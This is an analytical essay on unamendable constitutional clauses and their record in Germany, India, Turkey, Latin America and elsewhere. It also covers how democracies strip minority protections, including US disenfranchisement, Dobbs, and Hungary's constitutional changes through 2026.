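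Unamendable clauses used to be fairly rare. In *Unconstitutional Constitutional Amendments* (2017), the constitutional lawyer Yaniv Roznai found them in 17 per cent of the constitutions adopted between 1789 and 1944, 27 per cent of those from 1945 to 1988 and 54 per cent of those from 1989 to 2013. In the two-state model, a clause that works would cut the rate of loss to almost nothing if the commitment it protects is right, or the rate of correction if the commitment is wrong.

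### What the clauses cover and who enforces them

Some clauses list the articles or principles they protect. Others protect only the constitution's "spirit", as Norway's has since 1814. ConstitutionNet's *Limitations to constitutional amendments*, a guide for people drafting constitutions, warns that such vague wording might cause more uncertainty than stability.

Somebody also has to decide whether an amendment breaks the clause. In Germany, Turkey and the Czech Republic, constitutional courts have taken on that job. France has had an unamendable clause since 1884, when republicans declared that no amendment could abolish the republic. But France's Constitutional Council holds that it has no power to review amendments. In July 1940, before the council existed, parliament voted 569 to 80 to let Marshal Pétain write a new constitution despite the clause.

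A Czech case from 2009 shows how a court can enforce a clause, and how it can overreach. The government had fallen, and the parties agreed that the normal route to early elections was too slow. Parliament therefore passed a one-off constitutional act shortening its own term, by 172 votes to 9 in the lower house and 56 to 8 in the upper. Miloš Melčák, a deputy who would lose his seat early, complained to the Constitutional Court. The court reasoned in three steps:

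1. It could review constitutional acts, although the constitution mentioned only its power to review "laws".
2. This act was constitutional in form only, because it dealt with a single situation and laid down no general rule.
3. It therefore violated Article 9(2), which forbids changing "the essential requirements for a democratic state governed by the rule of law".

The court cancelled the election and compared the danger to the fall of Germany's Weimar Republic. Silvia Suteu (2024), in *Eternity Clauses and Electoral Democracy*, finds the comparison hard to believe, since almost everyone in parliament supported the act and the deputies were shortening their own term. Extending it would have been far more suspicious. The delay also seems to have changed who won, because the Social Democrats led the polls in 2009 but had lost much of their support by the 2010 election.

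The court soon became more cautious. Preuss (2019) recounts in *The Eternity Clause* that the court refused to review a controversial presidential amnesty in 2013. It later refused to strike down the minimum age of 40 for senators, reasoning that Article 9(2) limits future amendments but gives judges no power to correct the constitution's original text.

### Germany's Article 79(3)

The most influential clause is Article 79(3) of the Basic Law, which West Germany adopted as its constitution in 1949. Its drafters were thinking of the Enabling Act of March 1933, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws that departed from the constitution. The Reichstag passed the Act by 444 votes to 94 under the ordinary amendment procedure, which required a two-thirds majority. The police had arrested or driven out the Communist deputies, and stormtroopers filled the building. The two-thirds rule would not have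 stopped the Act even if every absent member had voted against it, because the 444 votes were about 69 per cent of the full membership, though many who cast them were under threat.

Article 79(3) forbids amendments that affect:

- the division of the country into *Länder*, or federal states;
- the participation of the *Länder*, in principle, in making federal law;
- the principles laid down in Articles 1 and 20.

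Article 1 declares human dignity inviolable and acknowledges human rights. It also makes the basic rights that follow binding on "the legislature, the executive and the judiciary", in Legislationline's English text. Article 20 covers democracy, the rule of law, the welfare state and federalism.

The wording is "Articles 1 *and* 20", which readers easily mistake for "1 *to* 20". The articles in between contain most of the familiar rights, such as free speech and freedom of religion. Parliament can amend those by a two-thirds vote in both houses, as long as it leaves the principles of Articles 1 and 20 intact.

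In 1968 West Germany's parliament amended the constitution to let the secret services intercept post and telephone calls without telling the people concerned or letting them go to court. The Constitutional Court upheld the amendment in 1970 by five votes to three, because the majority thought that Article 79(3) of the Basic Law prevents parliament from abandoning a principle but not from modifying how it applies. In 1993 parliament sharply restricted the right to asylum, which the drafters had included with the refugees of the Nazi years in mind. The court upheld that amendment too, and added that parliament could have abolished the right altogether. By 2024 it had never struck down an amendment under Article 79(3).

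So the clause is a defence against dictatorship, but a weak one against gradual backsliding. Its drafters did not even expect it to stop a dictator. Thomas Dehler, later West Germany's first justice minister, said it would only deny a revolution the "mask of legality". Preuss mentions two other scholars' speculation that Hitler might have failed if he had been forced to break such a clause openly. That is possible, but legality probably mattered little to the men who carried out the arrests of 1933.

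The court has also admitted that some of what Article 79(3) protects isn't essential to a free society. In 2017 it declined to ban the neo-Nazi NPD because the party was too weak to achieve its aims. According to Suteu, the court said it would ban parties only for attacking a narrower core of dignity, democracy and the rule of law. A party may campaign for a monarchy or a centralised state, since free democracies can have either. Germans can therefore lawfully argue for changes that their parliament can never make.

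The Basic Law bars parliament from changing certain principles, but it also provides for its own replacement. Under Article 146, the last article, the Basic Law will lapse on the day a constitution "freely adopted by the German people" takes effect. The drafters had expected reunification to bring a new constitution. When Germany reunified in 1990, the eastern *Länder* joined under the existing one instead, and parliament reworded Article 146 but kept it.

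On one reading, Article 79(3) binds parliament but not the people, so its protections last until the Germans adopt another constitution. On a stricter reading, a new constitution adopted under Article 146 would also have to respect the protected principles, because parliament rewrote Article 146 by amendment in 1990 and no amendment can permit what Article 79(3) forbids.

Germany's Constitutional Court leaned towards the first reading in its 2009 judgment on the European Union's Lisbon Treaty. It described Article 146 as confirming a "pre-constitutional right to give oneself a constitution", and held that only the people, by exercising that right, could give up Germany's statehood. It left open whether they would still be bound to respect human dignity when doing so. Niedobitek (2009) notes that the court counted sovereign statehood among the things the eternity clause protects. The clause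 does not mention statehood, so judges have partly decided what is protected, even though Germany's constitution has a written list.

Some way to replace even the unamendable clauses seems right, because the drafters of 1949 could have been mistaken about federalism or anything else they made permanent. But Article 146 doesn't specify a majority or a procedure. A government that lacked two-thirds of parliament could call a referendum on a new constitution and claim that a bare majority had spoken for the people.

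Until December 2024, an ordinary statute fixed the number of judges on Germany's Constitutional Court and their terms, so a simple majority in parliament could have packed the court that enforces the unamendable clause. Parliament then moved these rules into the Basic Law, but the rule that judges need two-thirds of the vote to be elected is still in ordinary law. The 2024 *Annual Review of Constitution-Building*, published by International IDEA, an intergovernmental body that supports democracy, counts Germany among its cases of "proactive constitutional resilience".

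### India's basic structure

India's constitution has no unamendable clause, but its Supreme Court created the equivalent. Kesavananda Bharati, the head of a Hindu monastery in Kerala, challenged land reforms that threatened the monastery's property. On 24 April 1973, the court ruled seven to six that Parliament may amend any part of the constitution but may not alter its *basic structure*.

The argument depended largely on what it means to amend a constitution. To amend it is to change it while keeping its identity, and Parliament has only the powers the constitution gives it, so Parliament cannot use its power to amend the constitution to destroy it. The judges in the majority gave different lists of what the basic structure contains, but the lists usually included democracy, secularism, federalism and the separation of powers. They did not include property, so the petitioner gained little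 from the case that created the doctrine.

The government responded the next day by passing over three senior judges from the majority and appointing a dissenter, A. N. Ray, as chief justice. In 1975, after a court voided Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's election, she declared an emergency, jailed opponents and had Parliament pass an amendment that barred courts from reviewing her election. The Supreme Court struck down that part of the amendment, although it upheld her election on other grounds. In 1976 Parliament declared that its power to amend had no limit and that no court could question an amendment, but the Supreme Court struck that down in 1980.

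Supporters of the doctrine cite these rulings. The 1980 decision is impressive, but it came after Gandhi had called and lost the 1977 election. During the emergency, the same court ruled four to one that prisoners held without trial could not ask a judge to release them, so the doctrine protected the constitution in those years much more than it protected prisoners.

With a written clause, everyone knows in advance, at least roughly, what cannot be amended. A judge-made doctrine can cover threats the drafters never imagined, and it has no text for a parliament to repeal. Its weakness is that judges themselves decide what the limits are. When the Czech court took up its own version of the doctrine, the dissenting judge Jan Musil warned that lawyers would end up deciding what was good for society.

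A doctrine of unamendability that judges infer without an explicit clause is not necessarily safer either. Slovakia's constitution has no eternity clause, as Preuss points out, but its Constitutional Court struck down an amendment in 2019. The following year, parliament amended the constitution to stop the court from reviewing constitutional laws. Indian judges had struck down a very similar restriction in 1980.

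### Ways round a clause

The simplest way around a clause that forbids certain amendments is to amend the clause first. If it does not protect itself, a parliament can repeal it and then pass the forbidden amendment. Portugal did something similar in 1989. Its 1976 constitution, written after a left-wing revolution, made collective ownership of the main means of production unamendable. By the 1980s most of the political class had changed its mind and the country had joined the European Communities, so parliament amended the list of protected principles, replacing collective ownership with a mixed economy. As with Prohibition, the constitution had treated a contested policy as a settled principle, and it is hard to regret that the Portuguese found a way out.

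A judge could answer that the first step, changing the clause itself, already violates it, and most German lawyers take this view of Article 79(3). Some drafters try to settle the matter by making the clause cover itself. Fiji's drafters did this, but the country's Supreme Court overrode them in 2025.

Fiji's constitution came from a government that had taken power in a coup. Abebe, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Annual Review of Constitution-Building*, explain that an amendment needed the support of three-quarters of parliament and then three-quarters of all *registered* voters. At a turnout of 75 per cent, everyone who voted would have had to approve. Another provision made these thresholds unamendable. In March 2025 the elected government tried to lower them anyway and fell one vote short in parliament, so it asked the Supreme Court for an opinion. The court recognised the constitution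 as generally valid because it had been effective and accepted for years, but refused to recognise the provision protecting the thresholds. It also lowered the thresholds to two-thirds of parliament and a simple majority of those voting.

Abebe and colleagues call the ruling audacious, but see no other lawful way for Fijians to have changed their constitution. They note that entrenchment is usually defended as a sober nation binding its drunken future self, and say that in Fiji the drunk had bound the sober. That seems fair, though it depends on a judgement about who was drunk. A court with the power to rewrite an amendment rule could also use that power for bad reasons.

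Governments can also replace the whole constitution. Guinea's 2010 constitution made the number and length of presidential terms unamendable. In 2020 President Alpha Condé held a referendum on a new constitution, argued that his earlier terms no longer counted, and won a third. Soldiers overthrew him in 2021. The charter they issued barred their leader, Mamady Doumbouya, from standing in the elections that would end military rule. Another constitution, adopted in September 2025, left out that ban, and he won the presidency in December.

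Replacing a constitution can even turn an unamendable clause into its opposite. Albania's 1925 constitution barred any amendment to the republican form of government. Three years later the country's president, Ahmet Zogu, declared himself king and brought in a new constitution, in which the clause protected the monarchy instead.

### Monarchy, religion and territory

Other countries have also tried to make permanent the kinds of things Albania's king chose to protect. Denmark's royal law of 1665, which made the king an absolute ruler, was meant to last forever. Morocco's present constitution shields both the monarchy and Islam. The notes to *Eternity clauses in post-conflict and post-authoritarian constitution-making* (Suteu, 2017) list Algeria, Bahrain and Iran among other countries that make Islam unamendable, while Turkey, Portugal and Angola do the same for secularism. At most one of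 these groups can be right about the proper relation between religion and the state, and perhaps neither is right for every country.

Ukraine's constitution prohibits amendments that would violate the country's territorial indivisibility, but this did not stop Russia from taking Crimea in 2014. Suteu sees this as a clear demonstration that such a principle can do little against an outside power. Territorial clauses can, however, have considerable force against a country's own citizens.

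Turkey is Suteu's main example. Its constitution makes the republic, secularism, the Turkish language and the unity of the state unamendable. Turkish courts have relied on secularism and territorial unity to ban political parties, 27 of them between 1961 and 2019 by one count she cites. In 1993 the Constitutional Court dissolved a party that had promoted Kurdish political and cultural rights. In 1998 it dissolved the Welfare Party, a religious party that had become the largest in the country and recently led the government.

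Ten years later the court went further and struck down an amendment. Some universities excluded women who wore headscarves, and parliament had voted to end this, with 411 of its 550 members in favour, citing equality and the right to education. The court held that the change violated secularism. Letting these women study seems to have been a correction. If so, the unamendable clause blocked a correction that about three-quarters of parliament supported. The ban faded within a few years anyway, once the higher-education authorities stopped enforcing it.

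Israel has no complete written constitution and no eternity clause, but its courts treat the state's "Jewish and democratic" character as a limit on what its parliament may enact. In 1965, long before that phrase entered the law, the Supreme Court upheld the exclusion of a mainly Arab party list from an election. The list had stressed that it opposed the state's Jewish character but not its democracy. The ruling kept people who might have proposed a fundamental change out of the legislature.

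Suteu draws several criticisms from such cases:

- Drafters often use these clauses as bargaining chips, so the clauses freeze a deal between the parties of the day.
- Many clauses define a national identity, and minorities who don't fit it cannot contest the definition by ordinary politics.
- Courts do not reliably distinguish an attack on democracy from a disagreement about what kind of democracy to have.
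- Countries are most likely to adopt the clauses when their democracy is new or fragile, which is also when misuse is most likely.

She offers her cases as illustrations, so they don't show how often clauses do more harm than good. A defender could also reply that the fault lies in what drafters choose to protect. Most of her objections would not apply to a clause that protected only something like the German court's narrow core of 2017. I think this reply answers the second criticism but does little to answer the fourth, because in a new and fragile democracy nobody can insist on a narrow list.

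Mill's distinction between keeping a law and silencing its critics also matters here. The Turkish and Israeli rulings shut critics out of politics, while the German ruling of 2017 mostly avoided doing so.

### Presidential term limits

A limit on presidential terms seems much better suited to permanent protection. It is neutral on religion and national identity, and it guarantees that voters regularly get a new leader, which helps them correct mistakes on every other subject. ConstitutionNet notes that formerly authoritarian countries with strong presidents sometimes make these limits unamendable, and gives Honduras, El Salvador, Niger and Mauritania as examples.

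Honduras's 1982 constitution limited presidents to one term. Any official who even proposed changing this limit would immediately lose office and be barred from public office for ten years. In 2009, soldiers expelled President Manuel Zelaya, whose opponents accused him of trying to use a new constitution to seek re-election.

In December 2012 the Honduran Congress, led by Juan Orlando Hernández, dismissed and replaced four of the five judges in the Supreme Court's constitutional chamber. Hernández became the country's president in 2014. In April 2015 the chamber set aside the ban on re-election, and he won a second term in the disputed 2017 election.

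The judges relied on human rights, holding that the ban violated the freedom of expression of people who wanted to discuss it and the political rights of people who wanted to stand for office. They had a point about expression, since a rule that punishes people for proposing a reform is hard to defend, but they could have struck out the punishment and kept the limit. They also took a doctrine meant to protect a constitution from later amendments and used it against the constitution's own original text, which the Czech court had declined to do over the age of senators.

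Bolivia's presidential term limit could be amended, but only with voters' approval. In February 2016 they refused, by about 51 per cent to 49, to let President Evo Morales stand again. In November 2017 the constitutional tribunal let him stand anyway. It reasoned that the American Convention on Human Rights gives every citizen the right to take part in government and to be elected, and that term limits are not among the restrictions the convention lists as permissible. Morales ran in 2019 and resigned that November amid protests over the vote count and pressure from the army.

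The Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which interprets the convention, rejected this reasoning in an advisory opinion of June 2021. It held that there is no human right to be re-elected indefinitely and that states may limit terms to protect representative democracy. It added that allowing a president to be re-elected without limit is incompatible with the convention. Its strongest argument is that political rights belong to all citizens, including those who want to compete for office, and that a president who never has to leave can use the power of the state to make competition meaningless.

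Bolivia's tribunal changed its position in 2023, and in May 2025 it confirmed that nobody may serve more than two terms. It had ruled for Morales while he was powerful, but by then he had lost that power and fallen out with the governing party.

El Salvador shows how different ways around an unamendable clause can be combined. Its constitution forbids any amendment to the articles on alternation in the presidency. In May 2021 the party of President Nayib Bukele used its new majority to replace all five judges of the constitutional chamber, and within months the new judges ruled that he could run for a second consecutive term. According to Abebe and colleagues, the party then changed the amendment procedure so that an amendment needed the approval of only one legislature instead of two successive ones. On 31 July 2025 the assembly abolished the term limit altogether by 57 votes to 3, in just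 under four hours.

### Whether the clauses work

Lawsuits over constitutional amendments are not especially rare. The political scientist Hein has collected 153 decisions from between 1945 and 2016 in which European constitutional and supreme courts ruled on whether an amendment was constitutional. He examines how the results relate to the wording of the clauses, the level of democracy and the politics of appointing judges, and he treats it as an open question whether such review protects democracy or endangers self-government. The number of decisions cannot settle that question, since the Czech court struck down a harmless amendment and the German court upheld serious restrictions on privacy and asylum.

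It is also hard to measure what a clause deters. If German politicians never propose abolishing the *Länder*, the clause may have deterred them, or they may never have wanted to. Comparing countries with and without such clauses doesn't solve the problem. Fragile democracies are more likely to adopt them, so the clauses could do some good everywhere and still appear mostly in countries where democracy fails.

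Term limits are a better test because a president who wants to stay in office has an obvious reason to attack them. *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (Versteeg et al., 2020) examines 234 presidents in 106 countries since 2000. About a third of those who reached their term limit tried to stay. They tried to amend or replace the constitution, have judges reinterpret it, or install a stand-in, and none simply ignored it. Some failed, usually because of widespread popular resistance, and courts seldom stopped anyone. The study covers term limits of every kind, so it does not isolate the effect of making them unamendable. But it gives little support to the idea that a stricter text alone will stop a president.

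*Do Constitutional Rights Make a Difference?* (Chilton and Versteeg, 2016) uses data on 186 countries to compare what constitutions guarantee with how governments behave. Chilton and Versteeg theorise that some rights, such as the right to form a trade union or a political party, produce organisations with members, money and a strong interest in defending those rights. Individual rights, such as free speech, usually leave scattered people to organise from nothing each time a government violates them.

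The results fit the theory. Governments respect the rights to form unions and parties better where the constitution guarantees them, but the individual rights show no such association. In a separate study of constitutional bans on torture, the same two researchers found no evidence that the bans reduce it. These are statistical associations, and a government that already tolerates unions may be more willing to protect them in a constitution. The researchers also did not test unamendable clauses. Still, the findings suggest that drafters who want a commitment to last should worry less about how strongly it is worded and more about who will be able to defend it.

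Drawing on the Czech experience, Preuss similarly thinks an eternity clause is safe only if most of the public and the political elite share its values. A clause could help when opinion is divided or a majority is briefly tempted to violate it, because the opposition could point to a clear breach. Otherwise, a country with such broad agreement arguably hardly needs one.

People may not respond to a breach, even a clear one. ConstitutionNet's *A Year in Constitution-Building* reports that only a handful of countries passed amendments adding democratic safeguards in 2025. In El Salvador the breach was very clear, but Bukele had won the previous year's election with roughly 85 per cent of the vote, and he met no resistance on the scale that has stopped presidents elsewhere.

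## How democracies remove minority protections

A government can often take rights away from a minority without amending the constitution. It can pass an ordinary law, rely on judges who interpret the existing text differently, or stop enforcing the protection. Political scientists call the gradual weakening of rights and institutions by elected governments *democratic erosion*, and most of it happens through legal steps.

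| Route | What changes | Whose agreement it takes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amendment | The constitution's text | Often two-thirds of parliament | Hungary's Fifteenth Amendment, 2025 |
| Ordinary legislation | A statute | A simple majority | Hungary's "child protection" law, 2021 |
| Judicial reinterpretation | The accepted meaning of the text | Most of the judges on the highest court | *Dobbs*, United States, 2022 |
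| Non-enforcement | What officials do | Nobody's, formally | Black voting rights in the US South after 1890 |

Entrenching a minority protection in a constitution directly makes it harder only to amend. Entrenchment can also block ordinary laws that violate the protection if judges are willing to strike them down, but it doesn't stop judges from changing their minds or make officials enforce the protection.

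### The Fifteenth Amendment in the South

Since 1870 the Fifteenth Amendment has forbidden American states to deny anyone the vote because of race. Black men voted in large numbers during Reconstruction, the years after the Civil War when the federal government oversaw the defeated southern states. In 1877 federal troops stopped protecting the last Republican governments there. Violence and fraud then reduced the Black vote, and from 1890 southern states rewrote their constitutions to exclude the Black voters who remained.

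Under Louisiana's constitution of 1898, a man could register to vote if he could read and write or owned property worth $300. If he failed both tests, he could still register if he, his father or his grandfather had been entitled to vote on 1 January 1867, when Black men in Louisiana were not. Nearly half the state's people were Black, and about 130,000 Black voters were registered in 1896. By 1900 there were about 5,300, and by 1904 about 1,300, a fall of 99 per cent from 1896.

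None of these rules mentioned race, but the president of the convention that wrote them was open about their purpose. He asked the delegates rhetorically whether the test let white men vote and stopped Black men from voting, and whether that was what they had come to do. Applying the Fifteenth Amendment required federal officials to look beyond the rules' wording, and nobody with the power to do so was willing. In 1890 the House of Representatives passed a bill for federal supervision of elections, but southern senators blocked it with a filibuster. Four years later Congress repealed most of the existing laws that protected voters. In *Williams v. Mississippi* (1898) the Supreme Court upheld Mississippi's similar rules because their wording did not discriminate.

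The Court went further in *Giles v. Harris* (1903). Jackson Giles, a Black man from Alabama, sued on behalf of himself and thousands of others whom officials had refused to register. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote for the majority that if the registration scheme was a fraud, as Giles alleged, the Court could not cure it by adding his name to the list. He added that a court order would achieve nothing if the white population was determined to keep Black people from voting. Giles would have to seek relief from the legislature and the executive, even though he could not vote for the politicians who ran them.

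Disenfranchisement therefore also removed the means of reversing it. The main remedy came only with the Voting Rights Act of 1965, which, among other things, barred some states from changing their election rules in ways that left minority voters worse off.

Southern states first passed laws that kept Black citizens from voting, and the federal government then failed to enforce the Fifteenth Amendment against them. The amendment remained in the Constitution, however, and was useful later. The Supreme Court relied on it to strike down grandfather clauses in 1915 and whites-only primary elections in 1944, and in 1965 Congress could legislate under its enforcement clause without needing three-quarters of the states to ratify a new amendment. But restoring the protection took two generations, too long to help most of the people who had lost it.

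### *Dobbs* and the meaning of liberty

On 24 June 2022 the US Supreme Court decided in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* that the Constitution does not protect a right to abortion. The Court had held the opposite in *Roe v. Wade* (1973) and confirmed the core of that ruling in 1992. The relevant constitutional text had not changed. Women are not a minority, but judges can withdraw a minority's rights in the same way. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote separately that the Court should also reconsider its rulings on contraception, gay sex and same-sex marriage.

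*Roe* had rested on the Fourteenth Amendment of 1868, which forbids states to deprive anyone of liberty without due process of law. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for the majority, argued that the amendment protects rights not listed in the Constitution only if they have deep roots in the country's history. By 1868, he wrote, three-quarters of the states had criminalized abortion at every stage of pregnancy. He concluded that *Roe* had been wrong from the start, and compared overruling it to the Court's reversal of its earlier approval of racial segregation. The three dissenting justices replied that the men who ratified the amendment did not regard women as equals, so reading "liberty" as those men did carries their prejudice into the present. They added that little had changed since 1992 except the Court's membership.

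People disagree on whether *Dobbs* was regression or correction mainly because they disagree about the moral status of a foetus. If a foetus has the same claim to protection as a child, then *Roe* stripped a defenceless group of its rights, and *Dobbs* let the states restore them. If it does not, *Dobbs* let the states force women to continue pregnancies without a good enough reason. Both sides can sincerely say that they are defending the vulnerable, which was not the case in the French vote to restore slavery in 1802.

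People's views on whether *Roe* was good law do not always match their moral views on abortion. The legal scholar John Hart Ely supported legal abortion but argued in 1973 that *Roe* was bad constitutional law. Defenders of *Dobbs* also often argue that it made the law easier to revise by returning a contested question to voters. Their opponents answer that a woman's control of her own body should not depend on a vote.

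Voters have since considered the question state by state. In August 2022, 59 per cent of Kansans rejected an amendment that would have removed abortion rights from their state constitution. In 2024, 57 per cent of Floridians voted to add such rights to theirs, but the measure failed because Florida requires 60 per cent.

### What the democracy indices show

International IDEA scores countries each year on Representation, Rights, Rule of Law and Participation. Its report *The Global State of Democracy 2026* (2026) found that more countries declined than advanced in 2025, for the 11th year running. *Global Democracy Report* (2026), the press release for the report, adds that about 57 per cent of countries fell on at least one key indicator between 2020 and 2025. Judicial independence reached a 36-year low and credible elections a 30-year low, while freedom of expression, press freedom and access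 to justice were at their worst in more than three decades. In the United States, nearly half of the 30 indicators were at their lowest since the data began in 1975.

The 57 per cent figure sounds worse than it is, because it includes countries where only one indicator fell. Across all indicators and countries, International IDEA found no change in 81 per cent of cases. The more indicators there are, the more likely it is that at least one will fall. If there were 30 independent indicators, each with a 3 per cent chance of declining, about 60 per cent of countries would have at least one decline.

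The V-Dem Institute in Gothenburg asks several thousand experts to rate countries on hundreds of questions, including whether all social groups enjoy the same civil liberties. In its March 2025 report, the institute counted 45 countries that were becoming more autocratic and found that freedom of expression was getting worse in 44.

Most of these headline figures describe institutions that everyone uses. These institutions matter for minorities because a minority that loses a vote in parliament usually turns next to the courts or the press. But a national score may hardly change when a law harms only a small group, so the indices can miss the losses that concern minorities most. Individual countries show more about how such losses happen, and Hungary is the fullest recent example.

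### Hungary under Fidesz

In April 2010 Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won about 53 per cent of the vote and 68 per cent of the seats in Hungary's single-chamber parliament. A two-thirds vote there could change any part of the constitution. Since 1995, the constitution had also required four-fifths of parliament to approve the procedure for writing a new one. But a two-thirds vote could repeal that requirement, and Fidesz repealed it in the summer of 2010. In April 2011 parliament adopted a new constitution, the Fundamental Law, by 262 votes to 44. Two opposition parties boycotted the vote.

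The Constitutional Court resisted for a while, but when it struck down laws, Fidesz wrote their contents into the constitution. Human Rights Watch's *Wrong Direction on Rights* (2013) describes amendments that reversed the court's rulings and kept it from considering the issues again. In World Politics Review's *Hungary Moves to End Constitutional Oversight of the Majority*, the legal scholar Gábor Halmai called such changes "the definite end of any constitutional oversight" of the parliamentary majority. Fidesz also abolished the rules that had given opposition parties a say in choosing constitutional judges.

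The party then made its policies hard to undo. Since the end of communism, Hungary had required a two-thirds vote for laws on a few basic matters, such as elections and the courts, to force the parties to compromise. Beáta Bakó explains in Verfassungsblog's *The Big Lie of Two Thirds Majority* (2026) that Fidesz renamed these "cardinal laws" and extended the category to pensions, asylum and some taxes, until it included more than thirty laws. The requirement does not constrain a party that holds two-thirds of the seats. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2025), a human rights group, made the same point about a later rule on emergency decrees, which would be a real restriction only for a future government with a smaller majority. Both rules fit Elster's remark that constitution-makers mostly bind others.

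Fidesz also changed the electoral system. It abolished the second round in the constituencies, so a candidate could win with less than half the vote, and it gave the winning party extra votes on its national list. Bakó says these changes helped the party keep turning an ordinary majority into a two-thirds one.

Gay and transgender Hungarians lost rights in stages. Euronews' *Hungary MPs vote to cut anti-LGBTQ+ legislation from Orbán-era law* (2026) dates the start of the rollback to 2020, when the government barred transgender people from changing their legal gender. In June 2021 parliament passed a law that kept material "depicting" or "promoting" homosexuality or gender change away from under-18s. The government presented the law as child protection. This appeal to fear for children fits what psychologists know about how people come to exclude others.

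The ban on Pride marches depended on three separate measures:

1. The 2021 law made it unlawful to show children material about homosexuality.
2. In March 2025 parliament changed the law on public assembly to forbid events that broke this rule. According to Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026* (2026), it also introduced fines for people who took part and let the police use facial recognition to identify them.
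3. On 14 April 2025 the Fifteenth Amendment gave children's right to protection and development priority over every other right except the right to life. Anyone who cited freedom of assembly in court would now be relying on a lower-ranking right.

Parliament passed the amendment by 140 votes to 21. Human Rights Watch (2025) reports that there was no public debate and that the president signed the amendment the same day. The third step made the ban much harder to challenge, and a later government would need two-thirds of parliament to undo it.

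Non-enforcement also helped. In June 2025 the police banned an LGBT event three times, although its organisers had twice won appeals in the Supreme Court. Budapest's mayor then declared Pride a municipal event to get around the assembly law, but the police banned that too. Hundreds of thousands marched anyway, in the largest Pride in the city's history. The authorities did not fine the marchers, but they opened a criminal investigation into the mayor.

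V-Dem stopped classifying Hungary as a democracy in 2020. But the Hungarian jurist András Sajó argues in *Enabling Democracy After Its Abuse* (2026) that Hungary, Poland and Serbia were never autocracies, because their leaders had to keep holding elections and could lose them.

### Tisza and the same two-thirds

Orbán lost the election of 12 April 2026 to Tisza, a new centre-right party led by Péter Magyar, which won 141 of the 199 seats (Uitz, *Out of Illiberal Christian Democracy*, 2026). The constitutional scholar Wojciech Sadurski warns in *Magyar's Constitutional Moment* (2026) that "the numbers lie". Tisza won 70 per cent of the seats with 54 per cent of the vote, while Fidesz won 26 per cent of the seats with 38 per cent of the vote. In 2022 Fidesz had also won 54 per cent of the vote, and had taken 68 per cent of the seats. Fidesz had built the electoral system to favour the strongest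 party, which in 2026 was Tisza. Turnout also rose from about 70 per cent in 2022 to 79 per cent in 2026, so Tisza received more votes than any other party in Hungary's democratic history.

Before the election, Talking Points Memo's *Hungary's Creep Toward Autocracy Helped Inspire Trump* predicted that a simple majority would leave Hungary's Tisza party "in office but out of power". Tisza won two-thirds of parliament, which allowed its government to amend the constitution twice in its first ten weeks.

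The Sixteenth Amendment, passed in June, limited prime ministers to eight years in office, including past service, which keeps Orbán from returning. The first draft also removed the constitutional basis of the Sovereignty Protection Office, which Orbán's critics saw as a tool for intimidating them. It would also have deleted every state body's duty to protect Hungary's "Christian culture", but Magyar stepped in to keep it.

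On 13 July parliament passed the much larger Seventeenth Amendment by 139 votes to 6, with Fidesz boycotting the session. Gizińska (2026), in *Amending Hungary's Constitution to dismantle Fidesz's grip on power*, sets out its main contents:

- It ended the term of President Tamás Sulyok, whom the Fidesz parliament had elected in 2024.
- It brought back a retirement age of 70 for Constitutional Court judges, which removed four of the fifteen, including the court's president, and cut judges' terms from twelve years to nine.
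- It let the court review budget and tax laws again and choose its own president.
- It barred anyone who has served twelve years in parliament from standing again. This will exclude 22 of the 52 Fidesz members.
- It took taxation, public finance, state assets and farmland sales out of the cardinal laws.
- It created an office to recover public assets that people had acquired unlawfully.

Human Rights Watch, in *Hungary* (2026), agreed that the government had a mandate to repair the damage but objected to its methods. The public had five days to comment. The constitution already provided for impeaching a president, with a hearing before the Constitutional Court, but the government chose to rewrite it instead. Human Rights Watch also compared the new retirement age with the one Fidesz introduced in 2011 to push out senior judges, which the European Union's top court found unlawful.

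That comparison is only partly fair. The age limit of 70 was part of the political compromise of 1989–90, and Fidesz abolished it to keep judges it liked. The limit of 62 that Fidesz imposed in 2011 was new. But applying even an old rule immediately to sitting judges removes particular people, and everyone knew who they were. Impeachment also had an obvious drawback, because it went through a court whose president was an ally of Orbán.

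*Temporary fixes and long-term commitments*, by Fazekas, Kádár and Novoszádek (2026) of the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, argues that the government could justify removing Sulyok, but only with a detailed explanation, which it did not give. The three lawyers would have ended the terms of all judges on the court whom one party had chosen alone. This would have removed more judges than the four affected by the age limit, but it would have done so because of how they were chosen, which has nothing to do with age. They consider the twelve-year limit on members of parliament the worst part of the amendment, because it falls mainly on the opposition. This criticism is hard to answer. Although restoring the court's powers makes it easier to correct the government of the day, excluding two-fifths of the main opposition party's members at the next election makes it harder.

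Magyar argues that voters gave him a "clear, huge two-thirds mandate to dismantle this system". The Heritage Foundation's *Democratic Mandate, Sovereign Duty* quotes him and replies that winning an election does not entitle a party to hollow out institutions. His government adds that officials Orbán put in place could have blocked its reforms, and that the amendments are temporary. It has promised a new constitution after wide consultation and a referendum. The Bulwark's sympathetic *What Does Hungary's New President Mean for Its Post-Orbán Future?* says people cannot judge such measures without looking at who is using them and why. That is true, but Orbán also claimed a mandate for a new beginning in 2010. If the test depends on intentions, anyone can easily believe they pass it, as the French deputies of 1802 show.

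Sulyok signed the amendment on 18 July and lost his office two days later. Hungary's parliament replaced him as president with András Baka, the chief justice whom Fidesz had forced out in much the same way in 2011, by changing the constitution. The European Court of Human Rights later ruled that Fidesz had violated Baka's rights. Baka told parliament that a constitution written only for the current majority would repeat the mistake the country was trying to overcome.

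### Whether the Pride restrictions still stand

Hungary's constitutional amendments of 2026 did not restore the rights of sexual minorities. Fazekas and colleagues point out that the Seventeenth Amendment left the restrictions on them in the constitution, along with a clause criminalising homelessness. Before the vote, the Hungarian Helsinki Committee had objected to leaving these in place in *The Draft 17th Amendment of the Fundamental Law*, and named Roma people and asylum seekers among those the remaining clauses harm. Magyar had avoided gay rights during the campaign, and a government can restore courts while being slow to restore the rights of an unpopular group.

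Pressure from outside Hungary seems to have sped up the change. On 21 April 2026 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the 2021 law violated EU law. Orbán, in his last days as prime minister, said Hungary would not comply. The EU also made repealing the law one of its conditions for releasing frozen funds. On 4 June prosecutors dropped the charges against Budapest's mayor and another Pride organiser, as Hamlin (2026) reports in *Hungarian Prosecutors Drop Pride-Related Charges Following EU Ruling*. The police accepted the organisers' notice of the 2026 march, which took place on 27 June while the laws against it were still in force.

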